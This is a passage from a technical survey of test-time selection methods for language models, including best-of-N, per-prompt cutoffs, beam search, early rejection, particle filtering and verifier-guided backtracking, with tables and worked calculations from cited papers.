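| Qwen2-1.5B | 44.1% | 64.2% | 66.0% | 63.2% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 63.6% | 76.1% | 76.9% | 75.5% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 81.5% | 83.9% | 84.3% | 84.5% |

The baseline is the best of several best-of-N methods that used a single model's score or the unweighted sum of all four. Once the program had corrected the score, randomness no longer helped, and hard selection beat the soft draw for every generator by 0.4 to 2.6 points. The gaps are at most about two reported standard deviations, but the test didn't favour hard selection, because the program had fitted the weights for the soft draw.

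*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking* (Khattar, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found some evidence in the other direction. The researchers tested simulated robot arms, so the result may not carry over to text. A model proposed 75 short sequences of movements at a time, and a physics simulator scored each for safety and progress. The researchers introduced errors into the simulator and compared hard and soft selection over 600 runs each. The table gives the share of runs that completed the task safely and, after the slash, the share with a safety violation.

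| Error in the simulator | Highest scorer | Soft draw |
|---|---|---|
| Arm responds too weakly | 48.7% / 7.8% | 53.0% / 5.2% |
| Arm responds too strongly | 47.8% / 9.5% | 52.2% / 7.2% |
| Random errors in object positions | 44.5% / 9.8% | 45.8% / 8.2% |

Without any selection, 43.8% of runs were safe and complete, and 10.3% had a violation. The soft draw's largest gain in safe completion was 4.3 points, about 1.5 standard errors if the runs were independent. Each soft result also comes from the best of four temperatures, and the best temperature differed between simulator errors. Taking the highest-scoring candidate with an error-free simulator gave 49.8% safe completion, less than the soft draw achieved with two of the faulty simulators. The soft draw's advantage may therefore be partly due to chance or to the scoring rule, which looked only five control steps ahead.

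Refitting the weights on safety and progress, as Wang and colleagues do for language models, didn't reliably solve the problem. When the arm responded too strongly, refitting raised safe completion from 68% to 86% in one group of tasks under soft selection, but the gain across all 57 held-out cases was only 1.6 points. Refitting made results worse when the arm responded too weakly.

Khattar and colleagues also tested a hard safety filter, which discarded every movement that the simulator predicted to be unsafe and chose the remaining one with the most progress. On the same saved decisions with random position errors, the number of unsafe movements that passed the filter and were chosen rose from 95 with five candidates to 161 with 75 candidates. A stricter cutoff couldn't have removed them, because the simulator had already given them a perfect safety score.

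## Whether one threshold can serve all prompts

A developer usually sets a cutoff from results averaged over many prompts, but the chance that a candidate with a given score is correct can differ between prompts. A score of 0.7 might mean a 90% chance on an arithmetic question and a 20% chance on a proof. *Adaptive Generate-Rank-Verify* (2026) therefore defines this chance separately for each prompt.

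If nearly all of a prompt's scores lie above the cutoff, the first candidate almost always passes, and the verifier adds little. If nearly all lie below it, the program rejects one candidate after another until it reaches its sampling limit. The worst case is a prompt that the generator can't solve. If the verifier's false positive rate is 1%, the program draws 100 candidates on average and then returns a wrong answer.

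### Two prompts with different score scales

Suppose a generator is right half the time on each of two prompts. On both, a candidate's chance of being correct equals its percentile among the generator's answers to that prompt, so a candidate at the 80th percentile has an 80% chance. The verifier's scores run evenly from 0 to 1 on the first prompt and from 1 to 2 on the second, perhaps because it gives higher scores to the second topic or to longer answers. The table compares three methods that each average three draws.

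| Method | First prompt | Second prompt | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed cutoff of 0.8 | 90% (5 draws) | 50% (1 draw) | 70.0% |
| Best-of-3 | 75% (3 draws) | 75% (3 draws) | 75.0% |
| Separate cutoffs, each keeping the top third | 83.3% (3 draws) | 83.3% (3 draws) | 83.3% |

With the fixed cutoff, the program uses five of every six draws on the first prompt and accepts every draw on the second. Raising the cutoff towards 1 can't bring the average above 75%, no matter how many draws the program makes. If the cutoff were above 1, the program would never finish the first prompt.

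This difference in scale is extreme. If the second prompt's scores ran from 0.25 to 1.25 instead, a shared cutoff of 0.75 would take three draws on average and reach 81.3%, only two points less than separate cutoffs. Best-of-3 matches the shared cutoff when the two scales are 0.58 apart, or two standard deviations of the scores on one prompt.

### How much scores drift in practice

*Optimal Stopping vs Best-Of-N for Inference Time Optimization* (Kalayci, Raman and Dughmi, 2025) reports that the median score from a single reward model varied widely across 100 prompts. Iyengar found a related pattern on SWE-Bench Verified, where the verifier's average score for a bug's patches had a correlation of 0.59 with the share of those patches that worked.

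Part of this is what a good verifier should do, because patches for easy bugs are more often correct. But it also makes the verifier look better at selecting patches than it is. Across all bugs, a correct patch outscored a wrong one 79% of the time. When both patches were for the same bug, the figure was 75%. Only the second figure matters when a program chooses among patches for one bug.

Two papers report that a single cutoff works well. *Reasoning on the Manifold* (2026) uses a cutoff of 0.75 for a consistency score that averages about 0.85 on correct answers and 0.60 on wrong ones, and reports that this value works across reasoning benchmarks without retuning. *When to Rethink* (2026) varied the cutoff used to choose between accepting a vision-language model's answer and having it reason again. Accuracy stayed fairly stable, and 0.5 was best on all five benchmarks.

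These results are averages over whole benchmarks, so they don't show that the cutoff suits each prompt. Two benchmarks with the same mix of the example's two prompts would have the same best fixed cutoff, even though it would treat the two prompts very differently.

### Why calibrated scores don't remove the problem

Even if scores were calibrated on every prompt, so that their scale didn't drift, the best cutoff would still vary with the prompt. Kalayci and colleagues show why by treating generation as the Pandora's box problem, a classic search problem in which someone pays to open boxes and can stop at any time, keeping the best prize found.

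Let $c$ be the cost of one draw, in the same units as the score, and let $W$ be the expected payoff of starting afresh, after paying for all the draws. The program should keep a candidate with score $v$ if $v$ is at least $W$, and otherwise start again. So $W$ equals the average of $\max(v, W)$ minus $c$, which rearranges to

$$\mathbb{E}[\max(0, v - W)] = c$$

The best cutoff is the score at which the expected improvement from one more draw is just enough to justify making that draw. Kalayci and colleagues call this score the fair-cap value.

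In the worked example, 30% of candidates score 0.8. With a penalty of 0.06 per draw, the cutoff $W$ satisfies $0.3 \times (0.8 - W) = 0.06$, so $W$ is 0.6 and the program keeps drawing until a candidate scores 0.8. If 80% of candidates for a harder prompt score 0.05 and 20% score 0.3, the cutoff is 0.04, so the program should accept the first candidate, whatever its score. Even if that candidate scores 0.05, another draw would improve the score by only $0.2 \times 0.25 = 0.05$ on average, which is less than the penalty. If the program used the first prompt's cutoff of 0.6 on the harder prompt, it would never stop drawing, because no candidate scores above 0.3.

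### Estimating a cutoff from the prompt's own samples

A cutoff defined as "the top 10% for this prompt" works on any score scale, but the program first has to estimate where the top 10% begins. Suppose it draws ten pilot candidates, takes their second-highest score as the cutoff, and then draws new candidates until one passes. This takes 20 draws on average, and the accepted candidate's average percentile is 90.9. Best-of-10 reaches the same average percentile with ten draws.

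The pilot is worthwhile when a developer needs many answers to the same prompt, for example as training data. With 100 pilot candidates and a cutoff at the eleventh-highest score, each answer takes ten further draws on average and has an average percentile of 94.6. Over 100 answers, the pilot adds one draw per answer, which brings the average to 11. Best-of-11 uses the same number of draws but has an average percentile of only 91.7.

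For a single answer to a new prompt, a stopping rule that uses only the order of the scores can't beat the average percentile of best-of-N with the same average number of draws. The highest of $n$ candidates has an average percentile of $n/(n+1)$, regardless of the order in which the high and low scores arrived. A rule that stops early on some runs and late on others averages $n/(n+1)$ over different values of $n$. Each extra draw adds less than the one before, so this average is no higher than the percentile from using the average $n$ every time. To do better, the program needs an assumption about the shape of the score distribution, so that it can use the sizes of the scores it has seen to estimate how much higher the next ones might go.

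Kalayci and colleagues make such an assumption. Their method works as follows:

1. The program draws a minimum number of responses and scores them.
2. It takes the exponential of each score and fits an exponential distribution to the values above the median.
3. From this fit it estimates the prompt's 99th-percentile score, $\kappa$, and converts each score $v$ into an acceptance rate, $\min(1,\, 2/(1 + e^{\kappa - v}))$. A response at the benchmark gets 1, and a response one point below it gets 0.54.
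4. It calculates the fair-cap value from an optimistic estimate of the upper tail. If the best response so far reaches that value, the program returns it. Otherwise it draws another response and repeats the calculation.

A variant leaves out the cost per draw and stops when the best response reaches a target acceptance rate, such as 0.9.

Tests of the adaptive method used 200 prompts, four generators and two reward models. When best-of-N was given the same average number of draws on each prompt, the adaptive method found the higher-scoring response in more than 54% of comparisons for most cost settings, counting a tie as half a win. For target acceptance rates of 0.75 and above, it needed 15–35% fewer draws than best-of-N to reach the same average.

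Both comparisons match the methods prompt by prompt, so the gains come from better timing on each prompt. A real system could also gain by moving draws from one prompt to another. But all the results use the reward model's score, so they can't show whether the responses were better or the method had found more misleadingly high scores.

### Tuning the cutoff on labelled data

A more common remedy is to choose the cutoff using a labelled pilot set. The developer generates several answers to each pilot prompt, checks which are correct, simulates the whole selection procedure at several cutoffs, and keeps the cutoff that gives the best result. Kim and colleagues suggest using cross-validation to choose the threshold at which their parallel generation stops.

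Iyengar's planning method takes this approach for software agents on SWE-Bench Verified. The data contained 22 patches by one agent for each of 492 bugs. The planner used half of the bugs to choose between no cutoff and cutoffs of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 for batches of 1 to 16 patches, then applied its choices to the other half. A bug counted as unfixed if no patch in the batch passed. The table gives the average loss compared with the best choice in hindsight.

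| Way of choosing the cutoff | Loss in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Planner that lets the verifier's error rates vary by bug | 0.33 |
| Planner that uses the same error rates for all bugs | 2.36 |
| Always 0.5 | 2.62 |
| No verifier | 3.58 |

Labelled data helped very little when the planner didn't account for differences between bugs. That version wrongly chose the strictest cutoff for batches of 16 because it ignored that the verifier is more lenient on easy bugs.

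Even the best plan used one cutoff for all bugs at a given batch size. With 16 patches, choosing the highest-scoring patch fixed 4.4 percentage points more bugs than the best of the three cutoffs. Part of this gap comes from batches in which no patch met the cutoff, though the results don't show how much.

### When the generator changes

A tuned cutoff can become outdated when the developer switches to a different generator. Iyengar compared wrong answers by two Llama 3.1 models on MATH-500. At a fixed cutoff, 16 of 19 reward models accepted wrong answers from the 70B model more often than wrong answers from the 8B model. Iyengar then adjusted the cutoff for each generator so that 90% of its correct answers passed. With the adjusted cutoffs, only 9 of the 19 reward models accepted the 70B model's wrong answers more often, about what chance would give.

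The old cutoff was too low for the stronger model's answers because the reward models gave them higher scores in general. The reward models had not become worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. Test suites have a similar problem but no cutoff to adjust. On the HumanEval programming problems, the original tests passed 1.5% of the wrong programs by Vicuna-7B and 31% of those by GPT-4o.

A higher false positive rate doesn't always make the accepted answers worse. Suppose a new generator is 60% accurate, up from 40% for the old one, while the share of wrong answers that pass rises from 10% to 20% and the share of correct answers that pass rises from 60% to 80%. Then 86% of accepted answers are correct, up from 80%.

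A system can also keep adjusting its cutoffs while it runs. *Online Verification of Language Model Responses Under Cost Constraints* (2026) describes a program that accepts a response scoring above an upper threshold, rejects one scoring below a lower threshold, and queries an oracle for the correct label in between. It occasionally queries the oracle about responses outside the middle range too, to find mistakes among those with very high or low scores. Each verifier has its own pair of thresholds because verifiers use different score scales, but all prompts share that pair.

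### Fixing the false acceptance rate

A developer can choose a cutoff by deciding what share of wrong answers to tolerate, instead of maximizing accuracy on the pilot set. With 1,000 wrong answers to calibration prompts, a cutoff at their 50th-highest score lets 5% of them pass. The developer can then count how many correct answers pass the same cutoff.

Bae (2026), in *Give Up to Get More*, applied this procedure to stored reward-model scores for answers by Llama-3.1-8B. The test used only hard problems, which Llama solved in less than 30% of attempts, and allowed an average of two attempts per problem. With a perfect verifier, the program solved 25.6% of the hard MATH500 problems and 23.3% of the hard GPQA problems.

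| Problems and reward model | Wrong answers accepted (target) | Correct answers accepted | Problems solved | Problems with a wrong answer accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500, Qwen process reward model | 1% | 15% | 3.5% | 1.5% |
| MATH500, Qwen process reward model | 5% | 54% | 12.6% | 7.2% |
| MATH500, InternLM2 | 1% | 2% | 0.5% | 2.1% |
| MATH500, InternLM2 | 5% | 7% | 2.1% | 8.2% |
| GPQA, ArmorRM | 1% | 3% | 0.5% | 1.6% |
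| GPQA, ArmorRM | 5% | 5% | 1.0% | 7.8% |
| GPQA, Qwen process reward model | 1% | 2% | 0.3% | 2.1% |
| GPQA, Qwen process reward model | 5% | 3% | 0.8% | 7.9% |

The 5% cutoff worked reasonably well for Qwen's model on MATH500, where 64% of accepted answers were correct. On GPQA, only 9–11% of the answers accepted at that cutoff were correct, which is no better than the generator's 12% accuracy without the verifier. A low false acceptance rate is little help if the verifier accepts correct answers just as rarely.

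The cutoffs met their targets almost exactly, with measured false acceptance rates of 1.0–1.2% and 5.0%. But these results include the half of the problems that Bae used to set each cutoff, so they aren't a clean test on new problems. An average rate can also hide large differences between prompts. Iyengar found that the public tests of CodeContests had a false positive rate of zero on most problems and a high rate on a few. On those few, resampling until something passes will often return a wrong answer.

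### Giving up on a prompt

If a generator solves a problem with probability $p$ per attempt, the chance that attempt $k+1$ is the first to succeed is $p(1-p)^k$. After five attempts, a sixth raises the chance of having solved the problem by 1.6 percentage points if $p = 0.5$, 5.9 if $p = 0.1$, and 0.1 if $p = 0.001$. A shared budget of attempts should therefore go mainly to problems of intermediate difficulty, but a fixed threshold with no limit on attempts uses the most attempts on problems the generator can't solve.

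Bae tested whether a program solves more problems if it uses a record of a related model's past successes to favour the problems that model solved. The baseline took turns among all unsolved problems, with an average budget of 16 attempts per problem. With a perfect verifier and Pythia-1.4B, a weak generator, using the record raised the share of MATH problems solved from 14% to 27%. Without the record, no policy beat taking turns by more than 0.3 percentage points. On easier problems with newer models, relying fully on the record could lower the share solved by up to 10.9 points.

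The gain shrank quickly as the verifier accepted more wrong answers. In a separate set of runs with the same generator, the gain was 11.1 points with a perfect verifier, 10.1 when it accepted 1% of wrong answers, 6.7 at 2% and 0.6 at 5%. At 5%, the baseline also stopped working on most of the hopeless problems, because the verifier soon accepted a wrong answer to each. Rejecting 20% of correct answers did not reduce the gain.

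With the real reward models, the gains were small. On the hard MATH500 problems, favouring solvable ones added 1.1 and 1.7 points with Qwen's model at its two cutoffs, compared with 2.5 points with a perfect verifier. The 95% interval for the 1.7-point gain narrowly includes zero. On GPQA, the same policy lost 2.7 points even with a perfect verifier, because the 70B model's record poorly predicted which problems the 8B model could solve.

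*DiSRouter* (2025) trains a model to decline prompts it is unlikely to answer well. For tasks with continuous quality scores, it sets the cutoff at a percentile of the model's scores over the whole training set. At the 80th percentile, the model should answer only when it predicts that its answer would score in the top 20% of that set. This cutoff rejects hard prompts altogether, whereas a percentile computed separately for each prompt always leaves some answer to accept. A cutoff shared across prompts suits systems that can pass a declined prompt to another model.

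The simplest protection is a cap on attempts. *LATTS* (Uscidda, Trager et al., 2025) allows at most 32 tries at each reasoning step. If none passes, the program can stop without an answer, keep the highest-scoring rejected step, redo the previous step, or restart the solution. On MATH500 with a cutoff of 0.99, redoing the previous step was more accurate than restarting and generated fewer tokens. The other two options used even fewer tokens but were less accurate.

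### A gradual rule as insurance

An earlier section showed that, for a single prompt, the best cutoff is at least as accurate as any soft rule that favours higher scores. But when prompts have different score scales, one cutoff can't be best for all of them, and a soft rule might lose less accuracy on the prompts where the cutoff is wrong.

Suppose scores are calibrated and spread evenly between 0 and 1, and we subtract 2 percentage points from accuracy for each draw. With a cutoff at the fair-cap value, 0.8, it takes five draws on average to accept a candidate, and the accepted candidate is correct 90% of the time. The net result is 80 points. If a prompt's scores are all 0.1 lower than usual, this cutoff has the same effect as a cutoff of 0.9 on the usual scores. The next table gives the net result for a step rule, a logistic rule with $\alpha = 20$ centred on the same cutoff, and a step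 rule that returns the best candidate seen if none of the first ten passes.

| Effective cutoff | Step | Logistic | Step with a cap of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 71.0 | 70.2 | 71.0 |
| 0.80 (intended) | 80.0 | 78.1 | 79.2 |
| 0.90 | 75.0 | 72.9 | 77.4 |
| 0.93 | 67.9 | 67.9 | 76.0 |
| 0.95 | 57.5 | 62.7 | 74.8 |
| 1.00 | Never stops | 36.4 | 70.9 |

The logistic rule outperforms the plain step rule when the cutoff is more than 0.13 too high. At 0.13 too high, the step rule accepts 7% of candidates instead of the intended 20%. If the cutoff is too low, the logistic rule does better only when the error reaches about 0.7. A gentler logistic rule, with $\alpha = 10$, starts to outperform the step rule at almost the same point but reaches only 74.1 when the cutoff is right.

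In this example, the cap is a better safeguard than the logistic rule against a cutoff that is too high. It lowers the result by 0.8 points when the cutoff is right, compared with 1.9 for the logistic rule, and keeps the result at 70.9 or above when the cutoff is too high. With the same cap added, the logistic rule would outperform the capped step once the cutoff is about 0.15 too high, and would lead by roughly two points at an effective cutoff of 1.

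A developer who is unsure of the cutoff can also lower it, because a cutoff that is too high does more damage than one that is too low. If the effective cutoff is equally likely to be 0.15 above or below the intended one, the step rule averages 67.1 points and the logistic rule 69.1 when the intended cutoff is 0.8. When the intended cutoff is 0.7, the step rule averages 76.1 and the logistic rule 74.5.

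Uscidda and colleagues came closest to testing this argument when they compared step cutoffs from 0.5 to 0.99 with the linear rule. With one solution per MATH500 problem, accuracy rose steadily with the cutoff, though stricter cutoffs also required generating more tokens. With many solutions and a weighted vote, the order reversed, and the linear rule was the most accurate at 128 solutions.

On the harder AIME problems, the 0.99 cutoff was best at every budget. On MATH500, looser hard cutoffs also did better than strict ones, so the linear rule seems to have succeeded there because it adds variety to a vote. The comparison doesn't include a logistic rule or measure how well each rule works when a prompt's scores shift, so the argument that soft rules protect against such shifts still depends on calculations like the one above.

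## Scoring unfinished text

A verifier that can score unfinished answers lets a generator abandon a bad start early, which can save a lot of compute. Suppose an answer has 18 steps, each step is sound half the time, and the verifier recognizes sound steps without error. Drawing whole answers until every step in one is sound takes $2^{18}$, or 262,144, answers on average. Redrawing each step until it is sound takes an average of 36 steps. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) shows more generally that selecting step by step can take exponentially less compute than selecting whole answers.

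A real verifier's score on a prefix (the text written so far) is a prediction, and later text can prove it wrong. A program that discards a prefix also discards every answer that could have followed from it.

### What a partial score predicts

A partial score is usually meant to estimate the prefix's value, the average final score if the generator finishes the text without further selection. On a right-or-wrong task, this is the share of continuations that end correctly. Developers typically let the generator finish many prefixes and train a model on the results.

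If a program has the exact value of each prefix, it can sample from a target distribution one step at a time. It picks each next step with probability proportional to the generator's probability times the value of the extended prefix. For the tilted distribution described earlier, the value must be the average of $e^{s/\beta}$ over the continuations, which can't be calculated from a forecast of the average score alone.

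Suppose every continuation of prefix A scores 0.5, while half the continuations of prefix B score 0 and half score 1. Both average 0.5. At an inverse temperature of 5, the correct weight is $e^{2.5} \approx 12.2$ for A and $(1 + e^5)/2 \approx 74.7$ for B, so B should get about six times A's weight. A verifier that predicted the average final score perfectly would rate the two equally.

Some methods skip the special training and apply an ordinary outcome reward model to the prefix. *TreeBoN* (2024) states the assumption behind one of these methods, which is that a high-scoring prefix that is complete in meaning leads to a high-scoring full text. Li, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Cascade Reward Sampling for Efficient Decoding-Time Alignment*, tested this with a 7B Llama model on HH-RLHF, a dataset of human preferences between chatbot replies. Prefix scores correlated strongly with final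 scores when the prefix ended at a natural break, and less strongly when it was cut at a fixed length.

### Final rejections and redraws

Suppose a threshold wrongly rejects 5% of sound steps. If each rejection is final, a sound 18-step answer is accepted with probability $0.95^{18}$, or about 40%, so the program loses about 60% of such answers. If the program redraws the rejected step instead, a wrong rejection wastes only one step.

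The next table also assumes that the generator writes a sound step 90% of the time and that the threshold catches 90% of unsound steps. An answer is correct only if all 18 steps are sound.

| After a rejection | Correct answers | Steps generated per finished answer |
|---|---|---|
| No verifier | 15% | 18 |
| Start the answer again | 81% | 93 |
| Redraw the step | 81% | 21 |

Starting again is as accurate as redrawing, but it takes more than four times as many steps because most attempts fail at some point.

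Redrawing works here because the verifier's mistakes vary from draw to draw. If the verifier rejected every sound version of 5% of the steps, the program would keep redrawing those steps until an unsound version passed. At most 40% of answers would then be correct, so the 60% loss would return. Redrawing also fails when the verifier flags a mistake one step late, because the program then redraws the step after the mistake. Redoing the previous step, one of the options that Uscidda and colleagues tested in LATTS, can fix such a mistake.

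### Beam search and per-step best-of-N

*Adaptive Parallel Monte Carlo Tree Search for Efficient Test-time Compute Scaling* (2026) describes beam search as alternating between two phases. The program extends each surviving prefix with several candidate steps, then scores all the extended prefixes and keeps the top few. The number it keeps is the beam width, and it never applies a fixed score cutoff. Per-step best-of-N is beam search with a width of 1, where the program draws N versions of the next step and keeps only the highest-scoring one.

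The beam width $b$ can change while the budget stays fixed. *Linking Process to Outcome* (2025) generates $N$ candidates at each step, keeps $b$ of them, and samples $N/b$ continuations from each. With $N = 20$, a width of 4 gives five continuations per prefix, and a width of 10 gives two.

Beam search compares candidates only with one another, so a verifier that scores everything on a prompt too low does no harm. A verifier that scores a single prefix too high can do harm. With a width of 4 and four continuations per prefix, that prefix's continuations can take all four places in one round, and every surviving answer then contains the prefix's mistake.

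The results of verifier-guided search depend heavily on the verifier. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) compared verifiers trained in different ways, using the same search procedure for each. Qwen3-1.7B generated the steps, with a beam width of 4 and 4, 8 or 12 continuations per prefix. The paper's method trains the verifier on both step and outcome labels. With 12 continuations and a 4B verifier, it beat training on outcomes alone by 4.9% on two mathematics benchmarks, MATH500 and Gaokao. A verifier trained on automatically generated step labels did much worse, and its Gaokao results varied considerably with the number of continuations.

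Longer answers also increase the number of samples that theory can show to be sufficient. *Provable Test-Time Scaling for Beam Search in LLM Reasoning* (2026) analyses a beam search that filters candidates with a threshold before pruning them. Its guarantee holds for a number of samples per prefix that includes a factor that grows with the square of the number of steps. A variant that ignores the reward model and picks the most probable answer avoids this factor, because its threshold doesn't have to allow for reward-model errors.

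Beam search can be a poor choice even with exact values. Rohatgi and colleagues construct an example in which, for a text of 20 random binary digits, the final reward is about 0.002 if the first digit is 1. If the first digit is 0, the reward is 1 when the last ten digits are all 0, and 0 otherwise. The average reward is therefore about 0.002 for texts that start with 1 and 0.001 for texts that start with 0. Beam search with any width up to 512 drops every text that starts with 0, so its final reward is 0.002. Sampling in proportion to the values starts with 0 a third of the time, and then always earns the full reward of 1.

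This failure can occur only with graded rewards. On a right-or-wrong task with exact values, always taking the best of all possible next steps leads to a correct answer if one exists. A prefix's value is an average over its continuations, so at least one continuation has a value at least as high. The value therefore never falls along the chosen path, and since it can only be 0 or 1 at the end of the text, a value that starts above 0 must end at 1.

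### Early rejection

Early rejection starts like best-of-N but stops weak candidates before they are finished. *Fast Best-of-N Decoding via Speculative Rejection* (Sun, Haider and colleagues, 2024) introduced a version that adapts to the memory of the graphics processor (GPU). The program starts far more answers than the GPU could hold at full length, for example 5,000. When memory is nearly full, a reward model scores the unfinished answers, and the program drops a set fraction with the lowest scores. It repeats this until the remaining answers are finished, then returns the one with the highest score.

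In one example, Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote 1,000 answers to the same prompt. The answer with the highest final score had scored 2.92 after 256 tokens. Rejecting every answer that scored below 2.92 at that point would have kept this one and, by Sun and colleagues' estimate, saved about 85.5% of the tokens. That estimate may leave out the first 256 tokens of each answer, which are generated before any answer can be rejected. If it includes them, the answers would have to average more than 1,700 tokens.

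Nobody knows the ideal cutoff in advance, and it varies between prompts. Dropping the lowest-scoring fraction of the batch avoids the problem of different score scales, but it can drop the answer that would have scored highest once finished. How often this happens depends on the correlation between partial and final scores. If both follow normal distributions with a correlation of 0.7, dropping the bottom half keeps the best of 1,000 answers 99.9% of the time, and dropping the bottom 90% keeps it about 91% of the time. With a correlation of 0.4, these figures fall to 92% and 51%.

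Sun and colleagues report that on AlpacaFarm, a set of chatbot prompts, best-of-N needed 16 to 32 GPUs to match the reward that speculative rejection reached on one GPU, with similar waiting times. They measured success by the reward model's own score, so the result shows that early rejection can imitate best-of-N with a very large N, including any resulting over-optimization.

The same idea can speed up beam search. *Accelerating LLM Reasoning via Early Rejection with Partial Reward Modeling* (2025) scores candidates partway through a step and completes only the promising ones. On three sets of mathematics problems, scoring after 64 tokens reduced floating-point operations by a factor of up to nine compared with ordinary beam search, with similar or higher accuracy.

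### Particle filtering

Puri, Sudalairaj and colleagues (2025) object in *Rollout Roulette* that beam search treats the scores as exact. They replace its pruning with particle filtering, a method from statistics that keeps a fixed number of partial answers, called particles. In each round, the generator adds one step to every particle and the verifier scores the results. The program then draws the next set of particles at random with replacement, with probabilities proportional to $e^s$, as in soft best-of-n. The new set may contain several copies of a high-scoring particle and none of a low-scoring one.

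The table shows one round with four particles. A beam search of width 2 with two continuations per prefix generates the same number of steps.

| Particle | Score | Chance per draw | Expected copies | Chance of disappearing | Copies in beam search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 35% | 1.39 | 18% | 2 |
| B | 0.7 | 28% | 1.14 | 26% | 2 |
| C | 0.4 | 21% | 0.84 | 39% | 0 |
| D | 0.1 | 16% | 0.63 | 51% | 0 |

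Four draws might give A, A, B and C. The two copies of A then diverge, because the generator samples a different next step for each. Particle D has about an even chance of surviving, which helps if the verifier has misjudged it. But the program loses A, its highest-scoring particle, in 18% of rounds, which beam search never does. With more particles in the same mix of scores, the chance of losing a given particle that scores 0.9 rises towards 25%, but the chance of losing every particle with that score becomes very small.

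The printed rule favors high scores less strongly than the theory behind it. Puri and colleagues derive weights proportional to the score itself, and a standard particle filter would draw in proportion to those weights. A would then have a 43% chance per draw and D only 5%. The printed rule uses $e^s$ instead, so with scores between 0 and 1, no particle can be more than 2.7 times as likely as another.

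But the rule applies in every round, so many weak selections can add up to a very strong one. If one particle's partial scores stay at 0.9 and another's stay at 0.4, the first particle's advantage grows by a factor of about 1.6 per round and reaches about 8,100 after 18 rounds.

### Pruning and resampling at equal budgets

Puri and colleagues compared particle filtering with best-of-N, weighted best-of-N and DVTS, which splits the budget between several independent beam searches to keep more variety. Each method generated 64 answers per problem, and a 7B process reward model scored them. The table gives percent accuracy on MATH500 before the slash and on the 30 problems of AIME 2024 after it.

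| Generator | One answer | Best-of-64 | DVTS | Particle filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 26.8 / 0.0 | 46.6 / 3.3 | 52.8 / 6.6 | 59.6 / 10.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 49.9 / 6.6 | 58.6 / 10.0 | 65.7 / 13.3 | 74.4 / 16.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 70.0 / 10.0 | 82.6 / 13.3 | 83.4 / 16.6 | 85.4 / 23.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 79.6 / 16.6 | 83.0 / 20.0 | 85.4 / 20.0 | 87.0 / 23.3 |

Particle filtering came first in every row. On MATH500, it led DVTS by 6.8 and 8.7 points with the Llama models, or two to three standard errors if the runs were independent. With the Qwen models, it led by at most 2 points, less than one standard error. On AIME, every lead was one or two problems. To match particle filtering with 8 answers, DVTS needed 32 on the smaller Llama model and 128 on the larger one.

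This is good evidence that random resampling can beat hard pruning, at least with weaker generators, but it doesn't isolate the effect of randomness. Puri and colleagues left out plain beam search because earlier work had found DVTS better at budgets above 16 and the available beam search code was slower. They also found that particle filtering worked best when the reward model gave the whole partial answer a single score, and it's unclear whether DVTS used the same scoring. A cleaner test would change only the selection rule and keep the scoring, budget and method of choosing the final answer the same.

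### Segment-wise rejection with a gradual rule

Cascade Reward Sampling applies rejection sampling to short pieces of text:

1. The generator writes until it becomes uncertain about the next token, which often marks the start of a new unit of meaning, or until it reaches a limit such as 32 tokens.
2. An outcome reward model scores the whole text so far, including the new segment.
3. The program keeps the segment with probability $\min(1, e^{(s-\tau)/\beta})$, where $\tau$ is a target score.
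4. If it rejects the segment, the generator writes another from the same point.

The target $\tau$ rises as the text grows, because longer prefixes tend to score higher.

This rule keeps every segment that reaches $\tau$ and treats them all alike. A segment that misses by $\beta$ has a 37% chance of being kept, and one that misses by $3\beta$ has a 5% chance. Li and colleagues' claim that the target guarantees a minimum final reward is true only as $\beta$ approaches 0 and the rule becomes a hard threshold.

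On HH-RLHF prompts with the 7B Llama model, the method took 76 minutes to write 100 responses, compared with 235 for best-of-20 and 224 for whole-answer rejection sampling. The method's average reward score was 8.30, compared with 7.65 for best-of-20, and its average GPT-4 grade was 6.28, compared with 5.80. With a 7B Mistral model, the reward score rose much more, from 7.61 to 12.49, but the GPT-4 grade rose only from 7.45 to 7.65. The two scales aren't directly comparable, but the contrast suggests that some of the Mistral gain was over-optimization. Neither baseline applied a hard threshold to segments, so the comparison shows the benefit of rejecting text early but not whether the gradual rule helped.

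### How small errors grow with length

Rohatgi and colleagues use a simple example to show how step-level errors build up. A generator writes random strings of the letters a, b and c, and a string is correct if it contains no c, so the ideal output is a random string of a's and b's. Suppose the verifier correctly scores any prefix containing a c as 0, but overrates prefixes ending in the letter a by 10%.

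A program that samples each letter in proportion to these values writes "a" with probability 52.4% instead of 50%. The difference hardly matters for a single letter, but the error grows with the length of the string. The total variation distance from the ideal distribution is about 0.08 for 18 letters, 0.19 for 100 and 0.55 for 1,000, increasing roughly with the square root of the length until it nears its maximum.

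Every string in this example is still correct, so a developer who wants any correct answer loses nothing. But the sample becomes increasingly distorted, which matters to a developer who wants it to be representative.

In a second example, the verifier's values are correct but arrive one token late, which does affect quality. The values never depend on the token the program is choosing, so sampling by them gives the same output as the generator alone. A hard rule does no better, because all candidates for the next token get the same score.

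Errors do not grow over the steps if each prefix's estimated value equals the average of the estimates for its continuations. The estimates are then exact values for a slightly different final score, so the output contains only the error in that final score. Separately trained step scores usually lack this consistency.

### Random backtracking

To limit the growth, Rohatgi and colleagues let the program delete text as well as add it. At each step, their method, VGB, either deletes the last token of the current prefix or adds a new one. It picks among the possible moves at random, with probability proportional to their weights. The weight for deleting is the current prefix's estimated value. The weight for adding a given token is the generator's probability for that token times the estimated value of the longer prefix.

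Suppose the current prefix has an estimated value of 0.5, and the generator is equally likely to add either of two tokens, which lead to values of 0.7 and 0.3. The weights are 0.5 for deleting the last token and 0.35 and 0.15 for adding each new token, so the program deletes half the time. If the prefix was overrated and its continuations average only 0.1, the program deletes 83% of the time, so the continuations' low scores correct the earlier mistake. This also makes a verifier useful when it catches mistakes late.

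In the long run, the method reaches each finished text with probability proportional to the generator's probability for that text times its final score. The estimates for unfinished text cancel out, so errors in them affect how long the method takes but not its eventual distribution over finished texts.

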